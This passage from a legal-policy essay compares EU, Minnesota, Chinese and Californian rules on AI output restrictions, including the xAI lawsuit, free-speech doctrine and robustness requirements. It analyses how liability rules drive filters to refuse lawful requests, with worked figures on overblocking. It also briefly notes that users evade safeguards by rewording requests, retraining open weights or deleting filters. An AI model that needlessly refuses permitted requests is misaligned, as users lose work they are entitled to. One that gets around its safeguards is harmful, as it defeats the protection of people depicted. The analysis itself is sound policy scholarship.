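The measures must suit the particular system rather than follow a compulsory checklist. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider that keeps control of its system, for example by running it on a website, might also have to follow up and report misuse.

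Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the preamble uses the softer phrase "sufficiently reduce". A filter that misses one unlawful request in a hundred might meet only the softer standard. Only the article is binding, but courts use preambles to interpret EU laws, so a provider with an imperfect filter would rely on the preamble's wording. The Commission has drafted guidelines on the ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that it is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027. The ban therefore applies without final guidance for at least its first weeks.

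Minnesota's law has no such steps. A person who owns or controls a service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify an image, and must not nudify an image on a user's behalf. The statute does not require that the company knew about the image, and it gives no defence to a company that tried to prevent it. A speaker on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called this "basically strict liability", and the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff's Lawfare article *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026) also treats the statute as a strict-liability law.

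The statute's wording supports that description, with one possible qualification. A company could argue that it does not "allow" a use that it forbids and tries to block. But that argument would not help it under the other clause, because a company whose chatbot makes the picture at a user's request has arguably nudified the image "on behalf of a user", even if its terms of service prohibit doing so.

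When xAI objected to strict liability, the Minnesota Attorney General responded by citing xAI's own figures for 2026, which include 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. The Attorney General argues that a company able to count so much illegal use cannot disclaim responsibility for it. This is a strong point against xAI, but the brief does not rely on any implied defence for careful companies, and a competitor with far better safeguards would be liable under the same wording for the few images it missed.

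There are still good arguments for strict liability. Under strict liability, a prosecutor needs only the image and proof of where it came from, whereas an EU authority has to establish what safeguards the provider had and what the state of the art was, usually from information that the provider holds. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to keep improving its safeguards after they have become adequate. Even good safeguards miss some images, and the company should arguably bear the resulting harm rather than the person pictured, because the company chose to offer the product.

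### What the laws exempt

Consent is the most important exemption in the EU text. It must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. Agreeing to pose for a nude photograph, for example, does not count as consent to appear in an AI-generated pornographic film. Under the preamble, providers that sell systems for making intimate material lawfully should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Existing services usually do less than this, and in one study that RAINN cited to the Minnesota legislature, fewer than half of the nudify apps asked whether the person depicted had agreed.

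Minnesota's restriction has no exemption for consent. The state argues in its brief that adults who want a nude photograph of themselves can take one. Leaving out the exemption avoids the difficulty of proving consent, but it also forbids some uses that harm nobody, such as an artist's AI-generated nude self-portrait.

The EU preamble leaves out several other kinds of material:

- nudes that do not depict an identifiable person
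- realistic pictures of partly undressed people, if they show no intimate parts or sexual activity
- artistic nudes that are not realistic depictions of an identifiable person
- simple edits to existing intimate material, such as a new background or better contrast, if they do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity
- medical uses with consent, and exceptionally without it, such as in an emergency when the patient cannot give it

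The main exemption in Minnesota's law covers services that require the user's "technical skill", which means substantial individual skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the result. It is meant to protect someone who spends an afternoon making a fake in Photoshop. A skilful fake may harm its victim just as much, but fewer people can make one. The exemption will be harder to apply as editing programs add AI features, because the same program may require great skill for one task and only a single sentence for another.

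The Minnesota Attorney General also reads the law as exempting parody, because a reasonable person would not mistake parody for fact. That reading protects an obviously absurd picture of a politician, but it offers less protection to a satirist who wants the picture to look real.

Testing needs an exemption too, because testers must try to make a system produce forbidden material to find out whether it will. For child sexual abuse material, the EU relies on national defences for people who act lawfully, and the preamble gives the example of red-teaming to check compliance with the ban. The ban on intimate images has no separate exemption for testers, but they can test with consenting adults or invented faces. HF 1606 does not mention testing and has no consent exemption, so it is less clear whether testers can use volunteers.

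### Penalties

The EU caps fines at €35 million or 7% of turnover. For most companies the higher figure applies, but for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000.

Minnesota sets a maximum penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, whatever the size of the company. One image could cost the same start-up more in Minnesota than the maximum penalty for breaking the EU ban. Minnesota also sets no limit on the total. TechSpot reports xAI's calculation that a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion.

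The $50 billion is the most xAI could owe. HF 1606 sets a ceiling of $500,000 and no minimum, so a court could impose a small penalty on a company that had taken great care. An earlier version of the bill was much harsher. The Minnesota House Research Department's summary of that version described a penalty of "not less than $500,000". Under that wording, $50 billion would have been the minimum for xAI.

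Minnesota also lets the person in the picture sue for up to three times their actual damages, as well as punitive damages, legal costs and a court order against the company. The EU bans create no such claim. They leave victims to the remedies in national law, which differ from one member state to another. A fine may deter the next company, but it does not pay for two months of lost work. (In Minnesota some of the fines would at least support victims of crime, because the state pays them into a dedicated account, as Davis and Pampuch (2026), in *Act Summary*, explain.)

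### AlgorithmWatch's demands

The human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch supported an EU ban but worried that a badly drafted one would also prohibit legitimate uses. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) published its demands in *Addition to the AI Act* in April, while the EU institutions were still negotiating. The final text met some of the demands fully and others only in part.

| Demand | Enacted text |
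|---|---|
| Define consent precisely and leave out people who do not exist | Adopted for intimate material |
| Hold providers liable only if they lack adequate safeguards | Adopted for systems with another purpose |
| Keep reviewing safeguards and let users report weaknesses | Partly: safeguards should match the state of the art, and providers must correct reported misuse |
| Protect open-source developers when others remove their safeguards | Partly: corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system |
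| Require consent whenever an app depicts a real person, except in art and satire | Only for systems intended to make intimate material |
| Disclose which AI models an app uses | Not part of the ban |

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann think it would be wrong to hold a provider liable for every conceivable use of its product, because jailbreaks can defeat even good safeguards. They would still not excuse weak protection, and they want safeguards to be as stringent as possible and tested regularly so that they stay that way.

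The EU was probably right not to adopt the broad consent rule. Someone removing a litter bin from a holiday photograph would need permission from everyone else in the photograph. Most people would tick a box confirming consent without asking for it, and so would someone making a fake nude. A consent requirement is more useful when requests are rare and the harm is serious, because the provider can then realistically check that consent was given.

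### What a filter does to lawful requests

A company's image generator might receive 100 million requests a year, of which 10,000 are for unlawful intimate images. If its filter stops 99% of the unlawful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the lawful ones, it still lets through about 100 unlawful requests and blocks about 100,000 lawful ones, or about ten for every unlawful request it stops. The lawful requests it blocks might come from a parent with a beach photograph, a doctor preparing a lecture or a student copying a Renaissance nude.

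The company could make the filter stricter. Suppose it then stops 99.9% of unlawful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of lawful ones:

| | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful images produced | 100 | 10 |
| Lawful requests refused | About 100,000 | About 1 million |
| Largest possible Minnesota penalty | $50 million | $5 million |

The stricter filter prevents 90 more unlawful images but causes 900,000 more refusals, or 10,000 for each image prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. Most people would readily accept that many refusals to prevent images of child abuse, but hardly anyone would accept them to prevent images of adults in swimwear, which Minnesota's definition may cover.

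Under strict liability, the company does not have to consider this question. The stricter filter could save it up to $45 million, or $50 for each extra lawful request it refuses. Few users pay close to $50 for a picture, so the company has a strong financial reason to refuse. It might even remove the feature.

But the size of the penalty matters as much as the standard. If courts usually imposed $5,000 per image instead of $500,000, each extra refusal would save a company only 50 cents. Some companies might then keep the original filter.

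Under the EU standard, 100 unlawful images do not automatically lead to a fine. An authority would ask whether the filter and the company's other safeguards were reasonable and adequate. If the original filter matched the state of the art and the company corrected the failures it learned about, it would have a good defence, and blocking another 900,000 lawful requests would do little to strengthen that defence. But 100 people would still have suffered the harm the law was meant to prevent. A better filter might also appear next year and make the old one inadequate.

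The reasonable-safeguards standard reduces the pressure to overblock only if companies know roughly what "adequate" means. A provider that cannot tell whether a 99% success rate is good enough, and risks losing 7% of its turnover, may choose a stricter filter anyway. So EDRi's fear of overblocking is reasonable, even though the EU avoided strict liability. Clear guidelines and published test results would help.

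Neither law penalises the wrongful refusal itself. Victims can complain about the images that get through, and regulators can count them, but a user who is wrongly refused an edit to a beach photograph will probably give up. A drafter who cares about both errors could require providers to measure and publish how often each occurs, and to offer a quick appeal against refusals.

Companies may change their products before a court fines anyone. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota before a judge ruled in September on xAI's request to suspend the law. According to the state's brief, xAI had acknowledged that it could selectively switch off the relevant image-editing feature. A precise switch causes little overblocking, but a company that cannot separate harmful edits from harmless ones must either block both or risk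 breaking the law.

### Open-weight releases

A developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer can no longer see the requests, suspend a user or repair copies people have already downloaded. Several safeguards on the EU's list, such as detecting abuse, work only while the provider controls the system.

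Other safeguards are part of the model itself. The developer can remove sexual images from the training data or train the model to refuse, although a skilled user may be able to undo either with further training. A separate filter is even weaker if the user can delete it by changing one line of code.

Under the EU rule, when people get around the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system and the way it was released, and the preamble mentions open-source releases. The ban also applies only if the system can produce the material without "significant technical modification", but Article 5 gives no test for when a modification is significant. Retraining a model for several days on thousands of pornographic images probably is, while deleting one line of code surely is not. The guidelines should also address small add-on files, which fall between these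 cases because an expert makes them once and anyone can then install them in a minute.

If somebody builds a nudify app from an open model, they become the provider of a system whose intended purpose is unlawful. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted liability to fall on the person who removed the protection. The principle is fair, but it may leave nobody against whom the law can be enforced. The original developer is often a known company, but the app's maker may be anonymous and far outside the EU.

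Minnesota's statute protects the open-weight developer much less. The developer may count as someone who owns software and allows people to download it, and the state can seek a penalty for each unlawful download. The technical-skill exemption might help if making a fake with the model required skill, but the statute defines that skill by the user's control over the picture, so the difficulty of installing the program may not count. Since the developer cannot filter requests after release, the safest response would be to publish only models that cannot produce realistic nudes, or not to publish the weights in Minnesota. Strict liability would therefore probably favour companies that keep their models on their own servers.

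### China's content categories

Both laws restrict a narrow class of images. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to almost everything a public chatbot might write. Article 4 forbids content that incites separatism or subversion of state power, endangers national security, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids violence, obscenity, false and harmful information, and the promotion of terrorism, extremism and ethnic hatred.

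A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 divides the risks into 31 items under five headings: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy is especially important. Regulators can use the list to build tests, so it is more practical than Article 4 alone.

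The Measures hold providers responsible for the content their services produce. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. The draft allowed three months for retraining. The final text sets no fixed deadline, which is more realistic because a developer cannot always know how long changing a model's behaviour will take.

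Some of these categories would be familiar in many countries. But a filter cannot recognise "harming the national image", unlike a fake nude, unless somebody makes a political judgment about which criticism is acceptable. If the boundary is vague and the consequences of crossing it are serious, a cautious provider will refuse to discuss whole subjects. It may not answer a question about a famine or a protest even if the answer would have been lawful. This is overblocking too, and it follows more from the vague definition than from the standard of liability.

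### Chatbots and minors

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have to deal with harm that develops over a conversation. Under California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, an operator may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

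SB 243 also contains a true output restriction. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This is close to the EU's standard of care. Enforcement is more like Minnesota's because injured people can sue, but the amounts are much smaller. They can recover $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

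Because the duties that protect children apply only when an operator "knows" that a user is a child, an operator that never asks about age may avoid them unless a child volunteers the information. If the law required every operator to verify age, however, adults would have to hand over identity documents or face scans to talk to a chatbot. A drafter could extend the duties to users the operator has good reason to think are children, for example because they mention their homework and teachers. That would remove the incentive for deliberate ignorance, but operators would sometimes treat adults as children.

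The draft measures on human-like AI services that China published in December 2025 went further. They would forbid chatbots from encouraging suicide or emotionally manipulating users, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly talked about suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft thus combines an output restriction with human oversight. A filter can detect explicit statements about suicide among millions of users at any hour, but deciding how to respond may require facts that only a person can find out.

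## Free-speech limits on output restrictions

US courts can strike down a law that restricts AI outputs, even if it defines the forbidden output precisely, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. xAI cites that amendment in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. According to Gizmodo, the company says the ban could cover an AI-generated picture of Illinois governor JB Pritzker and former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. Suppose a user asks Grok for that picture to mock them. The request is a good test of the arguments on both sides, because American law protects ridicule of politicians very strongly, but sumo wrestlers wear very little.

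### What a US court asks

A court first asks whether the law restricts speech, and whether that speech falls into one of the few unprotected categories, such as obscenity and child pornography. The sumo picture is neither obscene nor child pornography.

If the law restricts protected speech, the court asks whether it is content-based, meaning it targets speech because of what it communicates. A ban on using loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, while a ban on using them to criticise the governor is content-based.

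Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a content-based law. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest equally well. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, so the state must show only that it has a substantial interest and that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but often survive intermediate scrutiny.

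A company can also ask a court to strike down the whole law for overbreadth, even if the state could lawfully apply parts of it. The company must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. If 990 of every 1,000 pictures a law forbids were fake nudes of unwilling people and ten were satire, the law would probably survive, and the satirists would have to defend their own cases one by one. If 400 were satire, a court could strike down the whole law.

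Finally, courts look at what the law requires a defendant to have known or intended. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Such booksellers would stock only books they had read, so customers would lose access to many lawful books as well.

### Whose speech is the picture?

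These tests matter most if an AI output is somebody's protected speech. Salib, whose safety argument depends on output rules, says it is nobody's:

- The AI system has no constitutional rights, so the output cannot be its own protected speech.
- The developer built the system to say almost anything, and cannot predict what it will say. Most outputs express ideas that nobody at the company has considered.
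- The user asks a question to get something new. The answer is no more the user's speech than a friend's answer would be.
- A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people behind it, so owning the model adds nothing.

Salib argues convincingly that the sumo picture was not xAI's speech, since nobody at the company had the two governors in mind. His argument is weaker for the user, who chose the politicians, thought of the wrestling and wanted to make a point about them. Grok supplied details such as the lighting and the rolls of fat. A protester who tells a sign painter what to write is still speaking, even if the painter chooses the lettering. If the user had typed only "draw something funny about politics", Grok would have come up with the joke, and Salib's account would fit much better. He allows for narrow exceptions, but a statute covers both kinds of request, and a court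 can't sort millions of prompts by how much thought went into them.

Other scholars base protection for AI outputs on the rights of human speakers or listeners. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects these outputs through the rights of the system's creators and the rights of its users as both speakers and listeners. Cass Sunstein, whom Salib discusses, treats today's outputs as the user's speech.

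*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold 2026) also defends the developer's rights. AI companies select training data, set goals for their models and decide what the models will refuse. The Supreme Court has protected similar editorial choices by newspapers, parade organisers and social media companies. This argument is a good reason to stop a state from ordering Grok to refuse all jokes about its governor. It is a weaker reason to treat every picture Grok makes as xAI's speech, and it hardly helps xAI with fake nudes, because the company says its own rules also forbid users to make them.

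Barthold relies mainly on the listener's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to tell the post office that they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. The foreign propagandists had no First Amendment rights, but the Americans who wanted to read their work did. Similarly, the user has an interest in seeing the sumo picture even if no human drew it. If the user then posts it, that is the user's own speech.

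Salib also accepts that listeners have rights, and that AI outputs can be tools for speech, like theatres and radio waves. He thinks courts should apply more lenient tests to laws that burden listening or tools. Barthold warns that if AI outputs lack protection, a government could make a chatbot go silent on immigration enforcement or Gaza. China's chatbot rules show that governments do use such powers. But under Salib's approach, an American user could still challenge such an order as a listener, and *Lamont* shows that listeners sometimes win.

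The two sides disagree mainly about how demanding the test should be. Salib fears that the strictest tests would force legislators to narrow safety laws so far that the laws prevented much less harm. That fear is more persuasive for laboratory instructions than for political pictures, because an overcautious rule on nerve agents deprives the public of very little, whereas one on satire protects politicians from their critics. Kosseff told MPR News that courts will probably consider companies, users and recipients together, and that clear guidance may take several years.

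### The xAI lawsuit

Minnesota's governor signed HF 1606 on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law was due to take effect, and two days later asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure to stop enforcement. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on 31 July. These dates come from *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

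xAI next sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law until the end of the case. A court considers four things before granting one: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, how that harm compares with the harm to others, and the public interest. In August the federal government joined the dispute on xAI's side, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

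On 4 September Judge Frank refused again. He reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, and he found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he called the constitutional issues complex and put off deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment.

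The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Minnesota, paused enforcement on 2 October while xAI's appeal continues. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relays a CBS Minnesota report. The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote about the case on 4 November.

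Neither court has yet ruled on the free-speech claim, so the case does not show whether such bans are constitutional. The order could be a sign that xAI will win, because Eighth Circuit precedent requires anyone who wants to suspend a statute to show that they are likely to prevail, not merely that they have a fair chance. But the judges may also have wanted to keep things as they were while they studied a new question.

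### A ban on a tool or on a picture

The Minnesota Attorney General argues that the law regulates a product feature, not speech. He compares Grok's image editor to software that breaks the copy protection on DVDs, and cites a court that likened such software to lock picks for breaking into a bookshop. On this view, the law restricts conduct, so strict scrutiny does not apply. He adds that the ban treats nude images of politicians and pop stars the same way, so it takes no side in any debate.

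The comparison with lock picks is flawed because the harm from a "nudified" image comes from what the picture shows. DVD-cracking software breaks the lock in the same way whatever is on the disc, but nobody can tell whether an image editor has "nudified" someone without looking at the picture. The law does not favour one political view over another, but a law that is neutral between opinions can still regulate content by singling out a subject. For example, a state ban on every AI picture of a politician, friendly or hostile, would regulate content.

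In response, the Attorney General can cite the Supreme Court's holding that a law can require officials to look at speech and still be content-neutral, and its statement that nudity is not inherently expressive. A court might therefore treat the ban as a response to abuse rather than a judgment on ideas. That argument is much stronger for a fake nude of a classmate than for the sumo picture, where the bare flesh is part of the joke.

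He also says that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because it bans people who make nudified images and has sued some of them. xAI's interests do seem opposed to those of users who make fake pornography, but they match those of users who want political satire, since xAI wants to provide the sumo picture and the user wants to have it.

### Overbreadth

Mike Masnick calls the Minnesota ban "ridiculously overbroad" in a July 2026 essay from *strict scrutiny*, his and Gellis's collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt. He has no sympathy for xAI or nudify apps, but argues that the state already had a model for a lawful statute and ignored it.

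About a decade ago, Minnesota made it a crime to share private sexual images without consent. The state's Supreme Court upheld that law in 2020 under strict scrutiny. Masnick quotes the features that persuaded the judges, and the new ban lacks most of them:

| | Earlier law on sharing images | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden image | Private sexual images, which the statute defines in detail | Realistic images of an "intimate part", including the inner thigh |
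| Consent | Applies only without consent | No exemption |
| State of mind | The person shared the image intentionally and knew, or should have known, that its subject expected privacy | No requirement |
| Exemptions | Seven, including medicine, research and matters of public interest | Tools that need technical skill |

The Attorney General cites the same 2020 ruling to argue that non-consensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected", but the judges expressly refused to create a new category of unprotected speech. They upheld the law because it was narrow, so the ruling helps xAI at least as much as it helps the state.

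The Attorney General defends the ban's breadth by arguing that people can make the same picture in other ways. A satirist, for example, can use Photoshop. This argument comes from a case in which a court told a hypothetical teacher to show a film clip with an ordinary DVD player instead of decryption software. The DVD player is just as easy for the teacher to use, but the ban would cover any alternative as easy as Grok, which leaves the satirist much worse off.

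His position on satire is also unclear. He writes that a shirtless, muscular politician is acceptable if the satirist makes the image without automatic tools, which implies that the ban covers the Grok version. He then writes that the ban "fully exempts parody and satire". But the statute's test is only whether the *intimate part* looks real. Viewers know that the governors do not wrestle, but some might believe that the thighs in the image are really theirs. A federal court has to consider a narrow reading that the state proposes, and the Attorney General suggests asking Minnesota's Supreme Court what "intimate part" means if the answer is unclear. Either step could save part of the law, but an exemption for satire in the text would be safer.

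Even a poorly drafted law can survive an overbreadth challenge if most of its applications are lawful. xAI has described many innocent uses of Grok, such as dinosaur colouring pages and restored family photographs, but these do not count because the ban does not cover them. The Attorney General complains that the company has given no figures for protected images that the ban does forbid. The result may depend on how a court views pictures that put people in bathing suits, which Masnick notes Grok was widely known for making. If the court accepts that each such picture injures its subject, the ban has few unlawful applications, but if it decides that most of them are merely tasteless, the unlawful share is much larger.

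xAI also proposes enforcing existing laws instead, including a federal statute on removing intimate images. The Attorney General replies that this is like "setting out buckets" when one could stop the leak. Somebody has to find an image before anyone can remove it, and more than half of victims do not know who made theirs. This is the state's best argument under strict scrutiny, since an alternative counts only if it works as well. It justifies acting against the product, but not necessarily the lack of a consent exemption or the inclusion of the inner thigh.

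### State of mind

Kosseff emphasizes HF 1606's strict liability. He told MPR News that xAI's argument is about a "chilling effect", in which fear of punishment leads people to avoid lawful speech too. According to Kosseff, the company argues it has no business case for offering the technology in Minnesota on those terms.

The Attorney General replies that xAI already counts the abuse. But knowing that some users abuse a product is different from knowing that a particular picture is unlawful. The bookseller in *Smith* surely knew that some books were obscene, and knowing that did not mean he knew a particular book was.

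Unlike the bookseller, who did not write the books, xAI makes the pictures with its own model. It can test the model, retrain it and switch features off. That is a good reason to expect more of the company than of a shop, but it supports a duty to take care more than liability for every failure. A reasonable-safeguards standard like the EU's would remove much of the objection, but perhaps not all of it, because Minnesota's earlier law also required the person to share the image intentionally.

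xAI's change to Grok in Minnesota, which Ticong reported, could show that the law is working or that it is chilling speech. If Grok now refuses only fake nudes, the law has done what its supporters wanted. If it also refuses satire such as the sumo wrestlers, the public has lost some satire because the possible fine is so large.

### Election deepfakes

Laws against deceptive election deepfakes are harder to defend in court because they directly restrict political speech. California restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election content, including AI-generated images of candidates, and a court blocked much of that law on First Amendment grounds in 2025. Kosseff thinks Minnesota's nudification ban is easier to defend than California's election law because intimate fakes contribute much less to political debate.

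Minnesota has its own election-deepfake law, which has survived so far, but no court has approved it. Mary Franson, a state legislator who shares satirical videos of politicians, and another plaintiff challenged the law in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The Eighth Circuit refused them a preliminary injunction in 2026, and the challenge continues (Reason, 2026). Against xAI, the Attorney General now cites that decision, which requires a clear showing of irreparable harm even in a free-speech case.

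X brought a separate suit against the election law. A judge dismissed part of the suit in December 2025 and left the First Amendment claim on hold, according to FindLaw. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Fortune he was "almost positive" that X would win. He said that the First Amendment has no exception for false political speech, and that the threat of criminal penalties would lead platforms to remove anything that might be a deepfake.

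An election-deepfake law makes officials or companies decide which political statements are deceptive, while a well-drafted ban on intimate images only makes them decide whether a body is exposed and whether the person shown consented. The first kind of decision is more dangerous to free speech, and Minnesota's intimate-image ban moves towards it by covering images of a politician's thighs without explicitly exempting satire.

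### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) raised the speech question in a private lawsuit. A teenage boy died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and his mother sued the company. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her claims on First Amendment grounds. The judge wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. The court also concluded that the chatbot application was a product, so the mother could sue over defects in it.

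The judge in *Garcia* decided only that the case could go ahead on the arguments she had heard, though people sometimes cite it as a ruling that AI outputs have no constitutional protection. The parties later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning and no jury heard the evidence.

The mother framed her case around design choices, such as the lack of suitable safeguards for young users. An article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, objects that the harm came entirely from what the chatbot wrote, so the claim was content-based however she labeled it. AEI expects that strict scrutiny would have defeated the claim. Barthold similarly observes that books and films are products too.

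Free-speech objections are strong against a claim that would hold a company liable for a particular statement by its chatbot. They are weaker against a claim about age checks or usage limits, which a company could introduce without changing what the chatbot says to adults. Likewise, a statute that requires operators to check ages is more likely to survive a court challenge than one that lists subjects the chatbot must avoid.

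### Proportionality in the EU

The EU also protects expression, under Article 11 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, but its courts use a different test. Article 52 allows limits on a right if they are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights. Courts apply this same test to laws that forbid specific content, rather than a stricter one that few laws pass.

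Recital 14 of the Digital Omnibus defends the new bans as proportionate under the Charter, largely on the basis of the reasonable-safeguards standard, which Minnesota's law lacks. The person in the picture also has Charter rights to dignity and private life. A European court would weigh those rights against the user's freedom of expression, while an American court starts from the speech and asks the state to justify interfering with it.

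The sumo picture would probably be lawful in the EU if it showed the governors from the front, since men's chests and thighs are not on the EU's list of intimate parts. A view from behind would be riskier because a sumo belt leaves the buttocks bare. The absurdity of the wrestling match would not reduce that risk, because only the person has to look realistic for the ban to apply. One such picture would not make the provider liable, but a cautious provider might still block the whole genre. Courts have not yet decided how much satire the bans allow.

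### Whether oversight duties avoid the problem

A duty of human oversight usually raises fewer free-speech problems than an output restriction. If a law makes a loan officer read the file before the bank refuses an applicant, it regulates lending without restricting what the bank can say. Even people who reject Salib's argument that AI outputs are not protected speech would have little reason to object to such a law on free-speech grounds.

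The same duty could be worse than an output restriction if the system produces speech. Suppose a law required an employee to approve every picture of a politician before the user received it. Lawful pictures would be held for review along with unlawful ones, and the employee could quietly reject any that might cause trouble. A narrow ban would not cover the sumo picture. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak.

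Oversight laws also tend to require companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. xAI tested this limit too when it sued in December 2025 over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their models' training data. xAI argued, among other things, that the law would expose trade secrets and that its terms were too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law and found that xAI was unlikely to succeed on any of its constitutional claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

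That was a preliminary ruling by one district judge, but it fits the general pattern that US courts accept duties to disclose plain facts about a product more readily than duties to state an opinion on a disputed question. A legislature could probably require a bank to publish the number of times its loan officers reversed a refusal by its software last year. A law requiring xAI to publish an assessment of whether Grok is fair to both political parties would be much harder to defend.

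## Robustness requirements and tests before release

An output restriction works only if it holds when users try to get around it. If an image generator blocks a request to undress a colleague in a photograph but complies once the user rewords it, the restriction stops only users who give up after one attempt. Human oversight also depends on the system behaving consistently. A loan officer learns which kinds of applications the scoring software tends to get wrong and reads those more carefully. If an update shifts the errors to other kinds of applications, the officer keeps focusing on the original ones.

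Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as required despite errors, unusual inputs and deliberate attack. The AI Act's main robustness rule, Article 15, covers only high-risk systems such as the loan software. Most image generators are not high-risk, so their robustness duty comes from the output ban. Under the preamble to the European Union's Digital Omnibus, safeguards are judged against "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" as well as ordinary misuse, so a provider cannot defend a filter merely by showing that it blocks plain requests.

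### What Article 15 requires

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, without giving figures. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the provider chooses the level and has to justify it.

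The provider must also declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, any known circumstances that could affect them and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

A poorly chosen metric can mislead the person overseeing a system even when the reported figure is true. Suppose a vendor tests its credit software on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 950 repaid and 50 defaulted. The software would have refused 100 of them, including 70 who repaid and 30 who defaulted. It was right about 910 people, so the vendor can truthfully declare 91% accuracy, although a program that approved everybody would have scored 95%. A loan officer who knows only the 91% figure will assume that most refusals are sound,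 when 70% of them were mistakes. A useful declaration would give the error rate among refusals, because those are the decisions the officer has to review.

The officer can also compare the software's results with the declared levels. If the instructions lead the bank to expect refusals for about 10% of applicants, and one day the software refuses 30%, the officer has good reason to stop it and find out why.

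Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. For example, suppose a credit bureau's data feed breaks and reports everyone's income as zero. A robust system would detect the fault and send the applications to a bank officer instead of giving every applicant a low score. This works only if the bank has enough staff. If 400 applications arrive each day and two officers can review 25 each, 350 applicants will still be waiting at the end of the first day.

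Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate biased feedback loops, or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. For example, if lending software wrongly refuses most applicants from one district, the bank collects almost no evidence that they would have repaid, so each round of learning leaves the mistake in place. One remedy is to lend to a small random sample of borderline applicants and see whether they repay, although the bank then has to accept some extra defaults.

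The wording may not cover software that does not learn continuously. Many vendors retrain a model once a year and send customers the new version. The same loop can form, but a vendor might argue that a yearly replacement isn't a system that "continues to learn". The rule on substantial modification offers some protection, because an unplanned change that affects compliance requires a new assessment. Changes that the vendor planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, at least for systems that continue to learn.

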